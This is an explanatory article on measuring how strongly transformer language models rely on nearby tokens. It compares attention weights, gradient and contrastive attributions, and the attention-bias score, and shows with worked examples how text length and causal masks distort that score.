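# Measuring how much a transformer relies on nearby tokens with attention scores and gradients

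## How transformers use context and what relying on nearby tokens means

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence by passing information between its positions. In a language model, the sequence consists of tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it.

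Transformers pass information between positions through attention. Standard attention sets no limit on distance, so a token thousands of positions back is as reachable as the previous one. Researchers have to measure how much a trained model uses distant tokens. They mainly use attention scores, which show how the model distributes its attention over the input, and gradients, which show how strongly an output responds to a small change in each token. The two methods often give different results because of how a transformer computes its output.

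### From tokens to a prediction

A model might process the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" with each word as one token. After the first five words, it has to predict the sixth. The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, but the verb must agree with "keys", three positions earlier. In this example, the fifth position is the query position, which is the one whose output the model is computing.

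The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state.

Within a layer, an attention head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ by taking their dot product (multiply matching entries, then add up). Dividing by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in each key, gives a raw score, or logit:

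$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that large dot products would otherwise leave the next step with extremely small gradients. That next step is the softmax, which turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The head's output at position $i$ is the average of the values $v_j$, weighted by the attention weights $a_{ij}$, or $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. Suppose that one head, at "cabinet", gives the five tokens raw scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 2. The softmax converts these into weights of 0.07 for "The", 0.18 for "keys", 0.07 for "to", 0.18 for "the" and 0.50 for "cabinet", the query position.

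A layer contains several heads, each with its own matrices, so they can draw on different positions. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads per layer and six layers in each of its two halves. After the heads, a small feed-forward network transforms each position separately. After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at "cabinet" into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

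Residual connections complete the picture. Each block adds its result to the existing hidden state and does not overwrite it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the hidden state as a running sum:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \text{attention}_i + \text{feed-forward}_i$$

A token's own vector can therefore travel from the bottom of the stack to the top along the sum, a local route that no attention weight measures. From the second layer on, the hidden state at "cabinet" may also contain information about "keys", so a head that puts all its weight on "cabinet" can still be using a distant word.

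### Which positions a token can use, and how order enters

Models that generate text use causal attention, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A mask sets the raw scores of all later positions to minus infinity, and the softmax turns these into weights of exactly zero. At "cabinet", a causal model has five tokens available. The first few positions of any text have only close neighbours, so their locality is high whatever the model has learned.

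Models with two-way attention, such as BERT, which is used to classify and analyse text, have no such mask, so the hidden state at "cabinet" can also draw on "are" and "rusty". In these models, "nearby" includes tokens on both sides of a position.

Neither the dot product nor the softmax takes account of word order. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, states formally that if an attention layer has no mask or position information, shuffling its input only shuffles its output vectors in the same way. Each word would therefore get the same output vector in "keys to the cabinet" as in "cabinet to the keys". Causal attention is a partial exception. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained causal language models without position information, and these performed competitively with standard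 ones. They conjectured that the mask lets a model infer how many tokens precede each position.

Most models nevertheless receive position explicitly, through a position encoding. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector of sines and cosines to each token's initial vector. T5, a Google model from 2020, adds to each raw score a learned number that depends on the distance between the two tokens. Rotary encoding, which according to Li most open language models have adopted since 2022, rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position, so position affects their dot product only through the distance between the two tokens. Rotary encoding does not necessarily make attention fade steadily with distance, though people sometimes assume it does. Li explains that the terms involved are sines and cosines, which rise and fall as distance grows.

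A method called ALiBi (attention with linear biases) does build in a preference for recent tokens. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtract a penalty proportional to distance from each raw score before the softmax:

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} - m\,(i - j)$$

The slope $m$ is fixed before training and differs between heads. In a model with eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256, halving each time. With a slope of 1/2, the weights at "cabinet" in the running example change from 0.07, 0.18, 0.07, 0.18 and 0.50 to 0.01, 0.06, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.73. "Keys" loses two thirds of its weight, although the word itself is the same.

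The softmax exponentiates the scores, so the linear penalty becomes an exponential decay in the weights (*Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, 2024). At a slope of 1/2, a token gets about 0.61 times the weight of an otherwise identical token one step closer. At a slope of 1/256, the factor is 0.996, so the head barely favors nearby tokens. With fixed numerical precision, the decaying weights eventually round to zero. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) uses this rounding to prove that such a head gives non-zero attention only within a finite window.

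### Three meanings of "relies on nearby tokens"

Saying that a model relies on nearby tokens can mean that its attention heads put most of their weight on those tokens. It can also mean that the output is more sensitive to small changes in nearby tokens than in distant ones, or that the model would produce the same answer without the distant tokens.

A derivative measures sensitivity as the change in an output per unit of a very small change in an input. If raising an input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.006, the derivative is about 0.6. A token's vector has many entries, and the derivatives for all of them form a gradient. Researchers usually reduce the gradient to a single number by taking its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

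A toy version of the running example shows that some of the three claims can be true while others are false. Each token has its raw score from above and an amount of evidence that the subject is plural, which is 4 for "keys" and 0 for every other token. The head outputs the weighted average of the evidence, about 0.73, and the model writes "are" whenever this output exceeds 0.5. The query stays fixed throughout.

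Raising the raw score of "keys" by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.006, a derivative of 0.60. Raising its plural evidence by 0.01 adds about 0.0018, a derivative of 0.18. The norm of the two is 0.63. The same calculation for the other tokens, followed by deleting each token in turn and recomputing the softmax, gives these results:

| Token | Attention weight | Sensitivity | Output without the token |
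|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| keys | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| to | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| the | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| cabinet | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.46 |

"Cabinet" receives almost three times as much attention as "keys", although the output is equally sensitive to both. But "keys" is the only token whose removal makes the model write "is". Removing "cabinet" makes "are" more likely, because part of its attention weight shifts to "keys". If the last two tokens count as nearby, nearby tokens receive 68% of the attention and account for 52% of the total sensitivity, even though the model could produce the right verb without either of them.

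"Cabinet" has a high sensitivity because a small rise in its raw score would draw weight away from "keys", and adding a little plural evidence to its vector would have a large effect on the answer. These effects would occur only if the token's vector changed, so they don't imply that the unchanged token contributes to the answer.

Trained models show similar gaps between attention weight and effect on the output. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to sort elliptic curves into two types from a sequence of 128 numbers. In one head, the 11th number received an attention weight of 0.10. Konda then took the hidden state at one position from a curve of one type and inserted it into the computation for a curve of the other type. Doing this at the 11th position moved the output by less than 1% of the difference between the two curves'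 outputs. The largest effect, 3.4%, came from the 31st position, which had an attention weight below 0.01 in the same head. Because the model read number sequences rather than text and the weights come from a single head, the result shows that the gap can occur but not how common it is in language models.

The gap seems to widen with depth. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) compares how well attention scores and a gradient-based method recover the dependencies a model has learned. The two agreed fairly well in one-layer transformers, but in deep ones the attention scores were of little use for finding these dependencies. The paper attributes this to the mixing described above, since after several layers a position no longer represents only its own token.

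To measure how much context a model needs, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the minimal context length in *Short-Context Dominance* as the smallest number of most recent tokens with which the model still ranks the true next token first, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. In the toy example, it is four tokens, from "keys" to "cabinet". They found that the minimal context length was at most 96 tokens for 75–80% of sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens from long documents.

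That figure applies only to cases in which the model, given the full text, predicted the next token correctly and confidently, which leaves out many of the harder ones. The team's search also started at 32 tokens, so it did not test whether a window of two or five would be enough. The necessary context grew when they required the model's whole probability distribution, and not just its top choice, to stay close to the full-context one.

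### Two other uses of "attention bias"

One common measure of the first kind of reliance is the attention-bias score, which is the average attention per token inside a window of nearby positions divided by the average attention per token over all positions. A score of 1 means that tokens in the window receive the same attention, on average, as tokens overall. The name can be confused with two other things.

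In descriptions of model architecture, an attention bias is a number added to the raw scores before the softmax, as in T5 and ALiBi. It is part of the model's design, whereas the attention-bias score measures the resulting attention weights. A distance penalty tends to raise this score. In the running example, with the last two tokens as the window, ALiBi's penalty raises it from 1.7 to 2.2. But a head can also score highly without an added bias, because training produced queries and keys that match at short range.

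Social bias, such as a model's tendency to associate certain occupations with men, is a separate subject. A high attention-bias score does not indicate unfairness or error.

### Why researchers want these numbers

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2020), in *On the Importance of Local Information in Transformer Based Models*, paired the attention-bias score with a gradient measure. They applied both to two-way encoders for translation and text classification to compare a token's neighbours with the words grammatically related to it. They were partly motivated by efficiency, because if heads mostly use close tokens, a designer can save computation by restricting them to those tokens.

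This kind of saving is now routine. In sliding-window attention, most layers attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, while a few global layers attend to the full context. The larger models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) have five sliding-window layers for every global one. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) uses a window of 2,048 tokens in most of its layers. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), 27 of 32 layers store only the latest 128 tokens, which cuts the memory for keys and values at a context of 256,000 tokens from 32 GiB to 5 GiB. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) reports that many heads specialise in local context even when training gives them access to the full sequence, which may be one reason such designs lose little.

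The choice of measure can matter a great deal in practice. *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments, designed and run by an automated research system, on which 9 of a model's 36 layers should keep full attention while it processes a prompt. Choosing the layers by how much full attention improved the prediction of the correct answer gave 64.6% accuracy on a test of long conversations. Keeping every fourth layer gave 54.2%, and a rule based on attention patterns gave 38.2%. These results come from one model and one benchmark, and the attention-based rule was not run in its developers' preferred setting.

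Other users want to explain a single prediction, such as whether a model chose "are" because of "keys" or because the phrase is common. Others want to know whether a model that accepts a very long input uses all of it, which can depend on wording as well as distance. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that models found a distant passage when it shared a word with the question, but found a passage from a description only when it was nearby. A test built on shared words would therefore overstate how well the same models use distant text in general.

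## Choosing the output, the window and the comparison

The same model can look strongly or only moderately local, depending on how the researcher sets up the measurement. In tests by Vakilian and colleagues, the last 96 tokens of a government report were enough for the language model Llama 3 in 75% of cases when only its top choice counted, but in 36% when its whole probability distribution counted. For the last 64 tokens of Wikipedia articles, the figures were 78% and 32%.

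### The output

An attention weight always describes one head's output at one query position, so there is little to choose beyond the head and the layer when using attention scores. A gradient, however, can be taken of any quantity the model computes.

Pande and colleagues started from the output of a layer's attention heads, before the residual connection adds the position's own vector back in. This isolates what attention mixes in at that layer. Starting from the layer's final hidden state also includes the effects of the residual connection and the feed-forward network. Both options suit design questions, such as which layers could use a narrow window. But both outputs have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a norm over all of them also counts changes that later layers don't use.

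To explain a prediction, researchers commonly start from the predicted token's probability or its logit, the score that the model gives it before the final softmax. Ferrando and colleagues write the sensitivity of the logit $f_w$ of token $w$ to the input vector $x_i$ as

$$A_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_w \rVert$$

The sensitivity of a single logit can be misleading, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Raising every logit by the same amount counts as sensitivity but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The nearest word often has a similar effect, because it raises the logits of a whole class of words that could grammatically follow. For example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking" (Yin and Neubig, 2022, *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*). Standard methods usually give the highest score to the token just before the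 prediction, here "from", which must be followed by a verb ending in "-ing". That doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying".

Their remedy is to differentiate the gap between the logits of the target $w$ and an alternative $f$, called the foil:

$$A_i^{*} = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} (f_w - f_f) \rVert$$

With "crying" as the foil, the explanation points to "dog". With "walking", it points to "stop".

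The effect on a locality reading can be large. Suppose that in "The keys to the cabinet", each token's vector has two entries and the gradients of the logits for "are" and "is" are as follows:

| Token | Gradient for "are" | Gradient for "is" | Norm for "are" alone | Norm of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| cabinet | (3, 4) | (3, 3) | 5 | 1 |

"Cabinet" holds 83% of the sensitivity that these two tokens share when the output is the logit for "are", and 33% when it is the difference between the two logits. Some methods give each token a signed contribution to each logit, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) subtracts one contribution from the other. With norms, the gradients have to be subtracted before the norm is taken. Subtracting the norms instead would give "cabinet" 0.76 and "keys" 0, so the word that decides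 the verb would seem irrelevant.

Yin and Neubig tested the idea on 12 grammatical patterns from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical choice. For each pattern, they wrote a rule to mark the word that determines the correct choice, such as the subject of a verb. In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores matched the marked words better overall than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. For most methods, the improvement grew with the distance between the marked word and the prediction. Using a plain logit is therefore most likely to overstate reliance on nearby tokens when the marked word is further back, although in BLiMP's short sentences that means a few words.

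A contrastive score needs a sensible alternative token to compare with the model's output, and ordinary text doesn't supply one. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first wrong token in failed answers by Qwen3 models and for an alternative that would have corrected the answer. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable. Only 17% of failures on a test of long agent tasks met these conditions, compared with about 20% on tests of coding and instruction-following and 41% on a mathematics test. A contrastive locality score may therefore describe a small and unusually clear-cut part of a model's behaviour.

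The loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct token, needs no foil. Its gradient already contains a comparison:

$$\nabla \log p_w = \nabla f_w - \sum_k p_k \nabla f_k$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, minus the gradient of the correct token's logit. If only "are" and "is" have non-negligible probability, the loss gives the same local share as their logit difference, because the two gradients differ only by a factor common to every input token. The loss suits large samples of text because the correct next token is always available, but the choice of loss function can change the measured share.

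*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) puts several of these options into one formula. It measures the influence of token $t$ as $\lVert v^\top J_t \rVert$, where $J_t$ holds the derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to that token and $v$ is the direction of change to measure. Setting $v$ to the target token's row of the output matrix gives the influence on the target's logit, and subtracting the foil's row from it gives the influence on the difference between the two logits.

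Two other choices of $v$ cover the whole prediction. The first is the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the probability distribution most. Liu and colleagues recommend it for tasks such as translation, where several next words may be acceptable. The gradient of the usual measure of how far a distribution has moved would not work here, because that measure is at its minimum, zero, when the input is unchanged, so its gradient is zero for every token. The second is the direction of $y$ itself, which controls how sharply the distribution peaks and suits forecasts of number series. With this choice, Llama 3.2 relied mainly on recent values when it continued a random walk. In a chaotic series with recurring patterns, it used earlier stretches that resembled the latest one.

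### The window

A window of two tokens can fall entirely within one word. A tokenizer might split "establishments" into "est", "ablish" and "ments", so at "ments" both preceding tokens belong to the same word. Words are the better unit for questions about language, but tokens make sense for questions about how much computation a model needs, because sliding-window attention also counts tokens.

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) converted token weights to word weights by summing the attention to a split word's pieces and averaging the attention from them, so that each word's outgoing attention still sums to 1. The conversion affected about 8% of the words in their data. Vakilian and colleagues checked whether split words explained their finding that most predictions need little context, and saw no meaningful difference between whole words, first pieces and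 later pieces. Like their main result, this applies only to contexts of 32 tokens or more.

In a bidirectional model, the window can cover one side or both, but a single score for both sides doesn't show which side a head attends to. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next one. With a two-sided window, all nine would count as local, even though they carry information in opposite directions.

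Whether to count the query position's own token as local is a separate decision. Pande and colleagues count it. The choice makes little difference in BERT, where most heads put little attention on the current token, according to Clark and colleagues. It can matter more in causal models. In *Exclusive Self Attention*, Zhai (2026) found that tokens in a model with 1.3 billion parameters paid relatively high attention to their own positions. The heads' outputs also tended to resemble the current token's value vector, more so in later layers. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) describes heads in which some tokens attend only to themselves. For those tokens, the local share is 1 if the window includes the query position, even though the head takes nothing from neighbouring tokens.

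In the running example, "the" and "cabinet" together receive 68% of the attention at "cabinet". If we exclude "cabinet" itself, "the" receives just over a third of the remaining attention, the same share as the more distant "keys".

Leaving out the query position's own token makes sense when studying how a head gathers information from other positions, especially since the residual connection passes that token's vector on anyway. It makes less sense when explaining a next-token prediction, because the query position's own token is then the last token before the prediction and the nearest piece of context. Reporting that token on a separate line serves both purposes.

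### The comparison sets

Pande and colleagues divide the tokens of a sentence into three sets for each query position $i$:

- The local set $L_i$ contains the positions from $i-2$ to $i+2$.
- The syntactic set $S_i$ contains the tokens that have a grammatical relation to token $i$ and lie outside the local set.
- The unrelated set $U_i$ contains all the others.

Take "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" as the query position in a two-way model, and suppose that a parser links it to "keys" and "rusty". The local set is "the", "cabinet", "are" and "rusty", because the sentence ends one word after "are". The syntactic set contains only "keys". "The" and "to" at the start of the sentence are unrelated. Pande and colleagues average the sensitivities within each set and then over all query positions, so for the local set, with $\beta_{ij}$ as the sensitivity of output $i$ to token $j$:

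$$\gamma_{\text{local}} = \operatorname{avg}_i \left( \operatorname{avg}_{j \in L_i} \beta_{ij} \right)$$

"Rusty" counts as local despite its grammatical link because grammatically related words are so often close together. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) reports that grammatical relations span 3.89 tokens on average and that distance strongly predicts whether two tokens are related. A head that always attends to the next word will therefore attend to many grammatically related words without using any grammar.

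Clark and colleagues compared BERT's best head for each relation with a rule that always picks the word at one fixed distance. For nouns that modify another noun, the head found the right word 70.4% of the time and the rule 70.2%, so the head's accuracy alone would be misleading. For direct objects, the head scored 86.8% and the rule 40.0%, a gap that a fixed distance can't explain. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) calls a head syntactic only if its accuracy is at least 10% higher than that of always choosing the most frequent position for the relation.

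Every token in Pande and colleagues' syntactic set is at least three positions away, so comparing that set with the local set changes both distance and grammatical relation. The comparison can show that nearby tokens matter more than distant grammatical partners, but not whether a neighbour matters more when it is also a grammatical partner. Testing that would require comparing related and unrelated tokens at equal distances. The unrelated set may also include attention sinks, which draw heavy attention regardless of their content. For this reason, Tan and colleagues exclude special tokens when they normalise their scores.

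### Easy and hard predictions

Most words in ordinary text are predictable from the few before them, so an average over all predictions mainly describes the easy ones. If nine predictions in ten have a local share of 0.95 and the tenth has 0.40, the mean is about 0.90, which barely reflects the cases in which distant text matters.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, measured how unevenly tokens benefit from long context. For each token, they calculated how much higher its log-probability was given all the preceding text than given only a short stretch of it, such as 64 tokens. In government reports, most tokens gained less than 0.5. Fewer than 10% gained more than 2, which means the full context made them over seven times as probable.

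The same calculation can identify predictions worth scoring separately for locality. Fang and colleagues kept tokens that the long context made much easier to predict and that the model then predicted reasonably well. The second condition excludes tokens that are hard to predict in any context. On a retrieval test with known answers, the two conditions together separated answer tokens from the rest with 98.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the gain alone. Across nine models, the correlation between average prediction error and scores on a long-context benchmark was −0.18 for all tokens and −0.96 for the selected tokens. They used a separate, strong model to select the tokens, because using each model to select its own did not reveal differences in ability.

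In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) suspect that training has a similar problem because it gives every token equal weight, even though some need far more context than others. Word class seems to matter less. Vakilian and colleagues found that short contexts were usually enough for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, though adjectives and adverbs had a slightly greater need for long context.

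Averaging raw loss gradients gives almost no weight to confident correct predictions, because the gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct token approaches 1. Computing the local share for each prediction before averaging gives every prediction the same weight.

### Average per token and total share

Suppose a head spreads its attention over 1,000 tokens. Five nearby tokens receive 0.06 each, or 0.30 in all, and the other 995 share the remaining 0.70, or about 0.0007 each.

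| Figure | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby average divided by distant average | 85 | How much more attention does a typical nearby token get than a typical distant one? |
| Attention-bias score | 60 | How much more does it get than the average token in the text? |
| Local share | 0.30 | How much of the head's weighted average comes from the window? |

The head strongly prefers nearby tokens, but 70% of its weight lies outside the five-token window. Either average can show whether the head learned to favour close positions during training. Anyone planning to restrict the head to that window needs the local share, because the restriction would discard all the weight outside it.

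Text length also affects the two kinds of figure differently. In a text of 25 tokens, a head with the same local share of 0.30 would give each nearby token 0.06 and each distant one 0.035, so the ratio of the averages would be 1.7 instead of 85.

Neither the averages nor the share shows how the distant weight is spread. If a single distant token held 0.40 and the other 994 shared 0.30, every value in the table would stay the same, but that one token would outweigh the whole window. Also reporting the largest distant weight would reveal such a token.

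For gradients, the total share has an exact meaning when the output is a single number. If every token's vector moves by the same tiny distance, each in the direction that raises the output most, the output rises in proportion to the sum of the gradient norms. The local share is the fraction of that rise that comes from the window. Replacing a word moves its vector much further and rarely in that direction, so a local share of 0.30 doesn't mean that rewriting the nearby words would account for 30% of the change in the output.

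## Scoring a head's attention to nearby tokens

At each query position, the attention-bias score is the local share multiplied by a factor that depends on the text's length. Two heads scored on texts of different lengths can therefore have the same score but put very different fractions of their attention on nearby tokens, so a threshold for calling a head local means little unless the text length is also given.

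### The score and its range

For query position $i$, a window $W_i$ of $w$ tokens and a text of $T$ tokens, Pande and colleagues define the score as

$$B_i = \frac{\frac{1}{w}\sum_{j \in W_i} a_{ij}}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{ij}} = \frac{T\,\ell_i}{w}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the local share. The shorter form follows because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so the denominator is always $1/T$. In the running example, the text has five tokens and the window two, so a local share of 0.68 gives a score of 5 × 0.68 / 2 = 1.7.

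A head that spreads its attention evenly has a local share of $w/T$ and scores 1. Pande and colleagues expect roughly this value from a randomly initialised head. The score reaches its maximum, $T/w$, when the window receives all the attention. A head needs a local share of $cw/T$ to reach a score of $c$, which for a window of five tokens works out as follows:

| Text length | Highest possible score | Local share needed for a score of 3 |
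|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | impossible |
| 20 | 4 | 75% |
| 50 | 10 | 30% |
| 128 | 25.6 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1.5% |

A threshold of 3 is thus demanding for a short sentence and almost meaningless for a long document. One remedy is to rescale the score so that even attention gives 0 and wholly local attention gives 1 at every length:

$$\frac{B_i - 1}{T/w - 1} = \frac{\ell_i - w/T}{1 - w/T}$$

A score of 3 then becomes 0.67 in a text of 20 tokens and 0.22 in a text of 50. In long texts $w/T$ is close to zero, so the rescaled score nearly equals the local share, and the share alone is enough.

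The local share can change with the length of the text. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, trained language models on sequences of 2,048 tokens and then gave them documents four times as long. At each position, they added up the attention on the current token and the four before it, averaged over all heads and layers. This share fell at later positions, and it fell further in decoder-only models, the usual design for large language models, than in models with a separate encoder. Part of the fall may come from positions beyond the training length.

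The attention-bias score can rise even when a head puts a smaller share of its attention on nearby tokens. Suppose that share falls from 0.50 at position 500 to 0.25 at position 5,000. The score still rises from 50 to 250, because ten times as many tokens are available.

### Causal masks and cut-off windows

Pande and colleagues scored only bidirectional encoders. In a causal model, position $i$ can attend to only $i$ tokens, so the formula is wrong if its denominator averages over all $T$.

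Take a head that attends evenly to every visible token, and a window that contains only the current token and earlier ones. Each visible token receives $1/i$, so the average inside the window is also $1/i$. Dividing by $1/T$ gives a score of $T/i$. In a text of 100 tokens, this is 100 at the first position, 2 at the 50th and 1 at the last. The average over all positions is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{T}{i} = \sum_{i=1}^{100}\frac{1}{i} \approx 5.2$$

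A head with no preference for nearby tokens would therefore pass a threshold of 3, or even 5. The first ten positions account for more than half of the total.

The correction is to average over visible tokens only, in the window as well as in the denominator. If $w_i$ is the number of visible tokens in the window, the score becomes

$$B_i = \frac{i\,\ell_i}{w_i}$$

and the evenly attending head scores 1 at every position. A window that reaches two tokens ahead causes an error in the opposite direction if its size still counts the masked tokens. They add nothing to the sum, so dividing by five instead of three lowers the score by 40%.

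The range of the corrected score still depends on position. With a window of five past tokens, the first five positions always score exactly 1, because the window contains every token the head can attend to. No position before the 15th can reach 3. In a text of 100 tokens, a head with a local share of 0.30 wherever the window doesn't cover all the visible text averages about 3.1 under a causal mask, compared with 6 in a two-way model. Scores from the two kinds of model are therefore not comparable, even for texts of equal length. Plotting the local share by position, or leaving out the early positions, avoids the problem.

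Two-way models have a smaller version of this problem at both ends of the text. The first token has no left neighbours, so a window of two tokens on either side contains three tokens instead of five. If we still divide by five, a head that attends evenly to all tokens scores 0.6 at the first and last positions and 0.8 at the positions next to them, so its average over a ten-token sentence is 0.88. Dividing by the actual number of tokens in the window brings its score back to 1 at every position, but raises the maximum possible score near the ends. In a 20-token sentence, a head that attends only within the window then scores 6.7 at the first position and 4 in the middle.

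### From positions to one number per head

Pande and colleagues get one number per head by averaging the scores over the tokens of each sentence and then over sentences. Every sentence counts equally, but longer sentences produce larger scores. A head with a constant local share of 0.30 scores 0.6 in a sentence of 10 tokens and 5.4 in one of 90. The average of the two is 3.0, and nearly all of it comes from the longer sentence.

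A year later, the same team (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) kept the formula in *The heads hypothesis*, renamed it the sieve bias score, and also applied it to other sets of tokens, such as only the preceding tokens or only the special tokens that separate sentences. They found that a head's scores could vary widely between inputs, with a few very high values pulling up the average. One head averaged above 3, but a significance test did not support a true mean above 3. They therefore call a head local only if a one-tailed test rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that its mean score is at or below the threshold.

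The test guards against an unrepresentative sample of sentences, but it does not remove the dependence on length. Some of the spread between inputs probably comes from the factor $T$. Averaging local shares or rescaled scores removes that part before any test.

*The heads hypothesis* describes two other methods. One 2019 study calls a head local if its largest weight falls on an adjacent token in at least 90% of cases, and another study trained an image classifier to recognise local patterns in pictures of attention weights. The 90% rule doesn't use the text length, but it also ignores the size of the largest weight, so a head that gives the previous token a weight of 0.10 and every other token less would qualify.

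Averaging over heads also hides differences between them. If two of a layer's eight heads have a local share of 1 and the other six have 0.10, the layer's mean is 0.325, the same as if all eight heads had 0.325. Counting the heads above a threshold preserves this difference. A profile of the average weight at each distance loses it, but doesn't require choosing a window. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) plots this profile for two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In both, the current token and the tokens just before it received markedly more attention than tokens slightly further back. The paper gives this as a reason to keep the latest tokens permanently in fast memory.

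### How many heads are local

In their 2020 experiment, Pande and colleagues scored every encoder head in models for six tasks. The two translation tasks, English to German and English to Russian, used encoders with 48 heads each. The four classification tasks used BERT, which has 144 heads. They used 1,000 sentences per task and counted the heads whose average score exceeded thresholds from 1 to 5.

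In four of the six tasks, more than a quarter of the heads scored above 3. At every threshold, far fewer heads passed when the team scored attention to the grammatically related tokens outside the window instead of the tokens inside it. Local heads appeared throughout the model, but later layers had fewer.

These counts show that a preference for close tokens was common, but not that a quarter of the heads attended mostly to close tokens, because a head could pass the threshold in a 50-token input with 70% of its attention outside the window. Comparing the counts between tasks is also risky because inputs differ in length. The sentiment task uses single sentences and the paraphrase tasks use pairs, so an identical head could pass in one task and fail in another.

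The decline across layers doesn't have this problem, because every layer processed the same sentences. But it may be caused by separator tokens, which act as attention sinks. Later layers of BERT put much of their attention on these tokens, which lowers the local share even if the remaining attention is as local as before.

The comparison with grammar is harder to judge because the sets differ in size, although text length affects both scores equally. In a 20-token sentence, a score of 3 requires 75% of the attention for a window of five tokens but only 15% for a single grammatical partner. Grammatical heads can therefore reach the threshold with less attention, so set size doesn't explain why there are so few of them.

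Averaging over positions lowers the scores of heads that track grammatical relations, because each relation occurs at only some positions, whereas a head can favour nearby tokens at every position. Suppose a head that links verbs to their objects puts 80% of its attention on the right word at one position in ten and attends evenly elsewhere. In a 20-token sentence, its average score is 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.5, which is below the threshold even though the head reliably attends to the object whenever the relation occurs. Scoring each relation only where it occurs would be fairer.

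A high local share also doesn't guarantee that a head can do without distant tokens. Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, ranked the heads of Qwen3 language models by local share and restricted the most local half to a window of 1,024 tokens, without further training. They then tested how well the models found facts in long texts:

| Model size | Full attention | Most local half of heads restricted | Half of layers restricted at random |
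|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 92.7 | 12.3 | 38.0 |
| 8 billion parameters | 99.1 | 84.4 | 15.4 |

The ranking was useful for the larger model but worse than a random choice of layers for the smaller one. Ghaddar and colleagues argue that restricting some heads changes how local the others are, which makes a ranking made beforehand unreliable. Their method searches for a set of heads that can be restricted while preserving accuracy, and it scored 78.3 on the smaller model. Across four model sizes, when the method aimed to restrict half of all heads, it left out 26–30% of the heads it had restricted when aiming for a quarter. If a fixed order from local to global were enough, the larger set would include every head in the smaller one.

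### Mean attention distance

The attention-bias score treats a token just outside the window in the same way as one at the far end of the text. Mean attention distance avoids this cutoff by averaging the distances themselves, weighted by attention:

$$D_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,|i-j|$$

The measure comes from image models. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as tokens. In its lower layers, some heads attended to much of the image and others only to patches near the query position. Attention distances grew with depth, and most heads in the second half of the network attended widely. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found exceptions to this trend when it compared models trained in different ways. Models trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image had both local and global heads in their last layers, while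 several other training methods produced only global heads there.

Distances in text also need a correction for input length. *DeciMamba* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman et al., 2024) adapted the measure to Mamba, a type of model that processes sequences without attention. The average distance grew with the input length, which looked like better use of the context, but dividing by the input length showed that the fraction of the context in use fell sharply.

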